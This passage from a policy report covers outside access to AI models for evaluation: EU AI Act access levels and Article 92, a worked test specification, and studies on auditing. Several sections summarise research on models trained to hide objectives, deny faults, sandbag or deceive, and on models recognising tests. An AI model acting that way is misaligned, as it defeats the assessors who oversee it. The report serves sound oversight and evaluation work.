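| Model access | Queries, snapshots from training, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the assessor's examples, sampling settings, output probabilities, filter responses | Activations, fine-tuning with the assessor's own objective, direct access to filters |
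| Information | Topics in the training data, system instructions, assurances about internal tests, design and performance of filters | Connections to tools and data, detailed test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 requires | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or tools that make white-box access safe |
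| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The bottom row gives their interpretation of "appropriate" access in the Code. The Code allows for three standards. Best practice is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. State of the art is the forefront of research and technology, and more innovative methods go beyond it.

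Charnock and colleagues derive the details from specific clauses. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a model after its release the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that the security risks and costs are probably similar before release, so outside testers should get the same access then. Appendix 3.3 requires testers to assess how well safeguards withstand attack, which suggests that they may need fine-tuning and detailed information about the filters. Companies have already provided many of the items in AL2 at one time or another. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach".

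This is a reasonable reading of the Code, but developers could dispute it. Charnock and colleagues say that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Calling AL1 current best practice is also somewhat inconsistent with their finding that testers often do not get the 20 business days it includes. AL1's time allowance, at least, reflects the Code more than company practice.

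The labels are also less precise than they look. AL1 officially comes with "minimal information", yet it includes the design and performance of the filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but put raw reasoning and system instructions in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore include the reasoning or leave it out, depending on which paper's definition applied, so it is safer for the contract to list the items.

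### What researchers and testers ask for

Charnock and colleagues started largely from what companies already provide and what the Code asks for. Bucknall and Trager had started from what researchers need, analysing 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023. In 32 of these papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their employers had built. Another 22 used models with public weights, and only six relied entirely on a commercial API.

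The access researchers needed varied a great deal by field. Those who evaluated models' behaviour could often manage with queries alone, though many also wanted fine-tuning. Those who tried to make models safer relied heavily on fine-tuning, and none of their 19 papers used an API. Those who studied how networks work internally needed to read and alter both weights and activations.

These counts cover what researchers did with the access they had, so they omit projects abandoned for lack of access. The interviews partly fill that gap. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them primarily at universities, said that access often determined whether a project went ahead.

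Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with output probabilities, fine-tuning, better information about the models, and old versions that stay available. They also recommended "model families", sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers can see what causes an ability to appear. Their survey is old for this field, but the list still usefully complements the access levels. For example, a university team that studies how chatbots change over several years needs stable versions far more than it needs 20 days with a model's activations.

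The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, last updated in December 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. It recommends that developers share system instructions, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. It also recommends fine-tuning access if the developer's customers can fine-tune the model. But it gives no concrete criteria for when a tester needs each kind of access.

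SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, applies it by stating in its public reports which configurations it could access and for how long. If it thinks the access was too limited, it says so. Readers can then see that access was poor even when nobody agreed in advance on what would be enough, but the developer does not have to provide more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a range of publicly documented projects and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly, because the Forum had designed it for third-party tests of developers' systems.

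### What the European Commission can demand

Unlike AEF-1 and the Code, Article 92 of the AI Act does not depend on the developer's cooperation. Before any evaluation under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. To check compliance, the Office must also have requested information under Article 91 and found the answers insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks without making that request first, but only in models that the Act classes as posing such risks. The main trigger that the Act names for these investigations is an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

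Under the European Commission's published text of Article 92, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before making a request. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

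Under Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, each decision to request access must name the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how much the system can process in a given time). These minimums resemble the EU's banking rule that an interface for outsiders must be as fast as the one customers use, but they are weaker in one way because the Commission has to choose the numbers each time.

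Access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so none of the kinds that the regulation lists, from APIs to weights, is automatic. The list is not exhaustive, and its most useful phrase is probably the one about employees' levels of access. If a company's engineers work with a helpful-only model, the Commission can ask for it without knowing its name. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which would seem to rule out low rate limits and automatic bans on accounts that ask about weapons.

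The Commission may forbid the developer to log the Commission's access, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Logs would show the developer what the Commission was testing, and Uuk warns that the developer could then adapt the model's behaviour. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues more generally that it is hard to trust an evaluation when the evaluators lack privacy from the company they are evaluating. But without logs, the developer might not notice if a thief took over an evaluator's account that could reach the weights. A sensible decision would therefore have the Commission keep its own record of everything its evaluators do.

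The rules do not specify how long access lasts. The "time limit" in Article 2 is the date by which the developer must provide access, and neither article sets a minimum period. In comments on the draft, Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, and for an explicit right to versions both with and without safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions, although the phrase about employees probably covers them. The Commission can specify both the length of access and the versions in each decision.

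No request for model access under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. The Commission's power to make such requests took effect on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which sought documents and answers under Article 91. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and mentions an Article 92 evaluation only as a possible next step. The Commission has not named the recipients, so an unannounced request for access is possible.

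EU bodies have gained access to some models in other ways. In May 2026, before the powers applied, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had not made a similar offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nothing public suggests that this access came from an Article 92 decision.

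### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how a consumer chatbot responds to people who say they feel hopeless, have stopped eating or are thinking about suicide. A one-page specification, with illustrative numbers, could look like this.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the chatbot give distressed users advice that clinicians judge dangerous, and is the model or a filter at fault? |
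| Version | The public app with its usual instructions, filters, tools and memory. Half the conversations use adult accounts and half use teenage accounts. Every answer carries a version identifier, and the developer keeps that version available for 12 months. |
| Safeguards removed | The same system with its filters off. No helpful-only model. |
| Reasoning | The full text behind each answer that clinicians mark as dangerous, to read but not to copy. |
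| Filter responses | Which filters reacted to each message, and with what score. |
| Probabilities, activations, fine-tuning | Not requested. |
| Volume and cost | 400 scripts of ten user messages, run five times with filters on and five times with filters off: 40,000 messages. At least 100 messages a minute, free of charge. |
| Documents | System instructions, the developer's policy on self-harm, filter error rates by language, and the developer's own tests on this subject. |
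| Time | 30 business days: five to set up, 15 to run and mark the conversations, and ten to repeat tests and discuss errors with the developer. |
| Logging | Security records only. The developer does not read the test conversations or train on them. |
| Refusals | The developer explains in writing any item it refuses, and the assessor publishes the explanation with the results. |

The public version matters most here because the question is what users get. The assessor has no reason to ask for a helpful-only model, which would show how the system might talk without its safety training, because no distressed user will ever use it. Turning off the filters is more useful. The model might write a kind and sensible reply that a filter then replaces with a stock message and a telephone number. Some clinicians may consider that a failure, and only comparing replies with and without the filters would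 show whether the model or a filter caused it.

Each script has ten messages because advice that starts well can get worse as a conversation goes on. The design produces 4,000 conversations. If five clinicians share the marking, each has to read about 53 a day for 15 days, so the clinicians' time may well limit the study more than the interface does. The filter scores are the most sensitive items, since someone who had them could learn how to word a message to get past the filters. Finding out how often such conversations happen would require records of real users' conversations, which call for a separate request with its own privacy rules.

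In this specification, the queries and reasoning belong to AL1 and the filter responses to AL2, a mixture that Charnock and colleagues allow for. If the regulator had demanded AL3 instead, it would have received activations that its clinicians could not use, and might still have had no teenage accounts, which are not listed under any level.

### One standard or separate terms

The example supports setting at least the details of the terms case by case. So does Bucknall and Trager's survey, which found that needs differ widely between fields. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, also favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments. Its members have an interest in keeping control over the terms, but that does not make the point wrong. Kembery and colleagues add that a single scale from closed to open can mislead, because it suggests that each step up is equally useful for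 every purpose.

Separate terms are a problem because the outcome depends on who is negotiating. In May, one company volunteered access to the Commission and another did not, for reasons unrelated to what a test required. A university has much less influence than the Commission.

The best arrangement is probably a common form with a minimum for each purpose. The form would list and define each item, so that "reasoning" always meant the full text or always meant a summary. The minimum might include a version identifier, a workable rate limit, the system instructions and 20 business days of access. Assessors could ask for more if they explained why their question required it, and developers could give less only if they publicly explained why. Article 2 already provides much of this form for the Commission's own evaluations, but other assessors cannot use it.

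Developers may also treat a minimum as the most they need to offer. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the 20 business days in the Code. Many gave far less, so a minimum would still be an improvement, but whoever sets it should expect most developers to offer only that and should review it as models and testing methods change.

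## How much access, data and computing power a test needs

An assessor who asks for more than the minimum access has to show that the question requires it. Until recently there was little evidence to cite, because researchers compared kinds of access and paid less attention to data, meaning answers from the system, and to the computing power needed to analyse it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three together and found that the most useful resource depends on the question, and that one can sometimes replace another.

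### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in 2024, when all publicly known outside audits of leading commercial models were black-box. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures they did not think of. With the weights, a program can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. The attackers did not have those models' weights, but they developed the attacks on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore sometimes make up for missing access by doing extra work on a different model.

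Casper and colleagues also argued that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an assessor might want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only produce examples in which it did not. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on. The argument is sound in principle, but a classifier may fail to find the information only because the classifier is poor.

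In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a working algorithm auditor replied that an audit should decide whether a system treats some group badly, and that finding the cause is the engineers' job. This auditor uses all the available records of how the system treated real people, rather than invented test inputs. That answers much of the objection about guesswork, at least for a hiring or medical tool already in use, but it does not help with an unreleased model or a danger too rare to appear in any records. Few organisations give such records to independent researchers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*.

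### What auditing games found

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret fault and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues summarise the game as showing that access to the weights and training data led to the objective, while the team limited to an API did not find it. This is fairly weak evidence for white-box access in particular, because only one team was limited to the API and the game cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

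Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger game that runs automatically. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

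With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools needed no access to internals and raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used a second AI model to write varied, unusual prompts, such as unfinished texts for the model being tested to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on one of the easier groups of models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools did worse than conversation alone. One tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because the models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads.

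These results suggest that deeper access is not always better, but they depend on the investigator. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence that a tool had given it. A more capable investigator might learn more from activations. The successful black-box tools also need more than a chat window. For example, the tester has to be able to write the start of the model's reply or have the model write the user's next message. An access specification should therefore list these controls, which probably reveal much less than activations do.

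Fine-tuning may be more useful than access to activations for finding some faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to pick out models trained to underperform on tests, but could not do so reliably, even with access to activations. Brief fine-tuning on correct answers brought back the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

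### How to measure an exchange rate

None of these games shows how much extra data would make up for missing access. To find out, Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied three resources:

- **Access** starts with the model's final answer. The next level adds a confidence score or word probabilities, and further levels add the activations of the hidden layers, beginning with the layer closest to the output.
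- **Data** is the number of queries or answers the probe has to work with.
- **Compute** is the size of the probe, counted in weights, also called parameters.

They trained a probe 64 times, covering every combination of access, data and computing power, and tested it on cases not used in training. The results can be plotted as level curves, which join combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, much as contour lines on a map join places at the same height. If one curve passes through both "many answers, no internals" and "few answers, one hidden layer", an assessor can trade access for data, and the curve shows how much of one makes up for less of the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

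Audit quality has two measures. For estimates of a number, it is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the truth:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated value − true value|

If the true values are 0.10 and 0.30 and the estimates are 0.14 and 0.24, the errors are 0.04 and 0.06, and the mean absolute error is 0.05.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is a lie, the measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The probe gives every reply a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

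A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 80% of lies while wrongly flagging about 17% of honest replies. If 1% of all replies are lies, fewer than 5% of the flagged replies will be lies.

### Fairness gaps: data matters most

The first study measured the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

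Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and had the probe estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is what one would expect, because the gap is a fact about outputs and the assessor already has the outputs. What limits the estimate is the number of them. An assessor who simply compares the two averages can work out in advance how many are needed, using a standard formula:

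queries per group = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ margin)²

Here p is the rough share of favourable decisions, and the margin is the largest error the assessor will accept with 95% confidence. If about half the decisions are favourable, the assessor needs about 770 queries per group for a margin of 0.05 and about 4,800 for a margin of 0.02.

Computing power can replace many of these queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured a slightly different gap, the difference in a system's AUROC between two groups. In their method, the auditor trains two small models on the answers received so far. Both must match those answers closely, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The auditor then queries the system on the cases where the two models disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

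This method needed 144 queries to get the error down to 0.02 for a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had to judge people's professions from their biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05 on the biographies, it needed 148 instead of 212, a much smaller saving. The method reduces the number of queries to the company, but somebody still has to collect and label examples. The auditor started with about 50,000, already labelled with the right answer and the person's group.

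### Manipulated answers: access matters most

In the second study, a probe sends queries to a small classifier, and the developer cheats by sometimes reporting the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input so that it reversed the model's answer but kept its confidence about the same.

When the probe received only the yes-or-no answer, AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. Adding the confidence score raised it by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of what the model really processed. Together these gains brought the average to only about 0.69, although that includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100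 per classifier, but a larger probe rarely helped.

The access the probe needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In another version of the study, the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, so the model's confidence was unusually low, and the confidence score alone was enough to detect nearly all of them. A regulator would not know in advance which kind of cheating to expect. The study also covers only one of the ways a company's interface can mislead an assessor.

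### Lies: one hidden layer gives most of the benefit

The third study used four language models with public weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters each. It asked the models whether simple statements were true and instructed them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Meta's Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the text of the instruction.

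With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90 using the text of the replies and word probabilities, and 0.86 using the text alone. Adding one hidden layer raised it to 0.98. With one hidden layer but only 100 transcripts, it was 0.92. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

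| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

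Whether extra transcripts can make up for lacking access to a hidden layer depends heavily on the model. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with access to a hidden layer gave a far better test than 3,000 without it. For Gemma the two were about equal, and for Mistral the 3,000 transcripts worked better. A rule based only on tests of Qwen would overstate how much an assessor of Mistral needs internal access, and a rule based only on Mistral would leave an assessor of Qwen with a much weaker test than was possible.

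Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Probes that used word probabilities but no hidden layers did slightly better on these lies, at 0.57 and 0.56. On average, more training transcripts also made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on new lies.

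This is probably because the probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on. The models had been instructed to tell those lies, and their activations may contain traces of that instruction. If so, part of the 0.98 comes from detecting the instruction. An assessor of a commercial chatbot will usually look for lies that nobody asked for, so the 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well such a probe would work in practice.

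### How far the results apply

Two of the three studies used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. The third used real language models, but on one kind of task and with transcripts from a research dataset. None tested a closed commercial system. The testers also had no access beyond activations, so the studies cannot show what fine-tuning, weights, training data or logs would add, and developers guard several of these closely.

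A probe also can't replace an auditor, who can follow a hunch, ask an engineer a question and decide what to try next. A better method might get more from the same resources, so the studies show only that access added little for these probes. A larger probe barely helped to detect lies, but an assessor might instead use the same computing power to have an AI agent run thousands of conversations, which the studies did not test.

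The data were also unusually good because every transcript had a label showing whether it was a lie. The researchers who built the dataset could label them because they had checked whether the model gave the right answer under neutral instructions. A company can supply 3,000 replies in minutes, but an assessor may need weeks to find out which of them are lies.

For these reasons, regulations should not specify the exact trade-offs between access, data and computing power. The broad pattern is more reliable, at least for fairness gaps and manipulated answers, because it follows from what each question is about.

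### Choosing access by question

An assessor should first write down what the test will measure and how much error the decision can tolerate. The assessor should then ask whether two systems that always give the same answers could differ in the property being tested. If they could not, outputs are enough in principle, and the assessor should ask for more queries, faster querying and records of past decisions. For example, two hiring tools that make identical decisions are equally fair to applicants, even if their activations differ. An assessor who wants to measure what a model is able to do has reason to ask for access to internals, fine-tuning or documents, because models that give identical answers in a test may still differ in ability.

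A trial on open models can then show roughly how much of each resource the test needs. The assessor plants a known fault, varies the access and the amount of data, and sees which combinations find it. The trial should use several models, because Qwen and Mistral differed so much, and should include at least one kind of fault that the method was not built to detect. The assessor can ask for the combination that exposes the least while still being accurate enough.

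| Question | Ask for first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently? | Many queries, past decisions, group labels | Internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Confidence scores, first and last hidden layers | The answer alone was no better than guessing |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | Word probabilities, one hidden layer, labelled replies | Further layers added 0.01 or less on average |
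| Is it telling an unfamiliar kind of lie? | Many different examples of lies, several methods | More data of one kind could make detection worse |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Control over prompt format, then training data and activations | Mixed: black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but the API-only team failed in the 2025 game |
| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning | Activations alone were unreliable |

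These differences support Kembery and colleagues' doubts about a single scale such as AL1 to AL3, because a fairness audit may need a hundred times more queries but no deeper access.

### If a company refuses access to internals

The European Commission has to tailor its requests to the evaluation, and most other assessors have to negotiate for access. Both are in a stronger position if they know which alternatives they could accept.

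When a regulator's questions are about a system's outputs, it loses very little by giving up access to the internals. In return, it could ask for free queries at a guaranteed speed and records of past decisions. It could also pay for the computing power needed to run a method like Hartmann and colleagues', so the company would have to answer fewer queries.

For lie detection, a regulator could ask for word probabilities and several thousand replies, and accept a weaker test. It could also ask for a much smaller piece of the internals. In their study, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply, then compressed them from between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers to 256 before giving them to the probes. A developer could do this on its own servers and hand over only the 256 numbers. That would probably reveal far less than the weights or the raw activations, although the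 study did not test whether someone could use the numbers to reconstruct part of the model.

Casper and colleagues describe two ways to run white-box tests without letting the weights leave the company. In the first, the developer runs the assessor's analysis program on the private model, as in Shevlane's scheme, but also gives the assessor a mock model and mock data for developing the program. This protects the weights well, but the assessor has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. In the second, assessors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. This gives them more freedom to change their plans as they learn, but requires travel and staff time.

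A company may offer more queries instead of access to its model's internals. A regulator checking whether the company reports the model's real answers should not accept that trade, because extra queries did not improve Goyal and colleagues' probes when the probes used only final answers.

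## Checking that outsiders see what users get

A company can grant everything in an access specification and still leave the assessor studying something other than what users get. The research endpoint, the address to which testers send their requests, may run a different model from the public product, or the same model with different settings. The product may change the week after the test. A feed of usage data may leave out the conversations that matter most. The company, or the model itself, may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Some of this can happen without bad faith, because companies update their products constantly and a model can recognise a test without being instructed to.

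### The app and the API give different answers

Most researchers test chatbots through the API because it is easy to automate, and readers then assume the results also hold for the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested this assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps and to the closest matching APIs. They used new accounts, switched off memory, opened a fresh chat for every question and sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other.

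Across nine standard tests, seven systems were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API than in the app, but the gap varied a lot. On one test of common-sense reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking did 19 points worse in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app, so a buyer who relied on the API scores would have picked the wrong product.

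Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulating copies of the apps' system instructions, and separately varied the randomness and reasoning settings. With the instructions, the API's answers varied between repeats about as much as the app's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The remaining gap must come from parts of the product that outsiders cannot see or set, or from a different model version. The companies do not generally disclose which version the app uses.

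The gap can be much larger in long, emotional conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. For half of them, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API, so assessors cannot apply a standard correction to API results. The sample is small, but OpenAI's documentation had presented those API models as a way to evaluate the app.

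Some features have no API version. According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), ChatGPT has a health mode that switches on when someone asks a personal health question and can draw on medical records the user has connected. An API test of medical advice would not cover this mode.

### Detecting a swapped model

An API might also run something other than the model it names. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. Most research on this is about companies that host other developers' models, but the same could happen on a developer's own research endpoint.

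Outsiders cannot reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a one-line instruction could often make models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba claim to be Meta's Llama. They also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing style. Earlier classifiers of this kind had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but theirs did no better than chance at separating a model from its quantised copy.

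A better approach is to compare the API's answers statistically with those from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tested one such method on a provider that mixed in answers from a quantised version. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the method flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer method, looks for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and scores every answer from the API:

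z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected from the model) ÷ standard deviation of that surprise

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and an answer's surprise is the sum over its tokens. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first fits a single temperature (the setting for randomness) to remove that shift. It then counts the answers with a z-score above 3 and flags a problem if there are more than honest settings produce.

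With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, this method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it missed the swap every time. An older method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught none of the 10% swaps in the part of the comparison that included it, although *API-TAIL* had adapted it for this purpose.

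Both methods require the weights of the named model, so independent researchers cannot use these methods on GPT or Claude. The European Commission could demand the weights, but it would then have to verify that the product used those weights.

A failed test also doesn't prove that a company gave outsiders a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models and found that 17 of them had been used in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed an identity check based on characteristic answers. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour does not identify its cause, and that even a match with another known model supports a claim of substitution without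 proving it. Regulators should apply the same caution before fining anyone.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, are much more sensitive than text. They can reveal quantisation, according to Cai and colleagues, but they also vary slightly with the hardware. The auditor again needs a reference copy, and for a closed model, an outsider can only compare the endpoint's current results with earlier ones from the same endpoint.

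### Products that change after the test

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made that comparison every hour. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints for more than four months, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The test compares two periods:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability in period 2 − mean log-probability in period 1|

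If S is much larger than the endpoint's usual variation, something has changed. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. The method flagged 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that a company can keep a version stable if it wants to. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

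The method cannot show what changed or whether it matters. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and answer it with the old model.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name in the API stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's results from August, which used the same opening prompts and model name. Harmful behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one in August, but good ones were far more common in October. The model name ended in "latest", so OpenAI could point it at a new version without telling users.

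Settings can hide changes in a model's behavior as well as cause them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested only one small reasoning model. Still, companies often shorten reasoning to save money, so a test result should always state the reasoning setting.

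### Proof from hardware

Hardware attestation checks what software is running instead of inferring it from the system's answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how this works. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's own operating system cannot read. When software loads there, the chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The auditor sends a new random number, and the chip returns a report containing the number and the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report.

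If the hash covers the weights, the auditor learns which model is loaded without seeing the weights themselves. The slowdown seems tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one Nvidia chip with 64 simultaneous requests, and the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety tests themselves inside sealed hardware and publishing signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that the model answering them has passed the tests.

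Attestation has to cover the machines that serve the public, because a company could attest its research endpoint correctly but serve users from other machines. Filters, or a router that picks a model for each message, may also sit outside the sealed area. The scheme works best if ordinary users' apps also request attestation reports, and it needs the company's cooperation throughout.

| Check | What it needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
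|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | Answers and a copy of the named model | Some answers probably came from another model | Which one; small or similar substitutions |
| Log-probabilities against a copy | Token probabilities and a copy of the named model | Even subtle changes, such as quantisation | Small differences that hardware may explain |
| Log-probabilities over time | Token probabilities from the same endpoint | Something changed, and roughly when | What changed; whether the endpoint ever matched the app |
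| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips, a known hash and the company's cooperation | This software and these weights loaded on this machine | Where the public's requests go; anything outside the sealed area |

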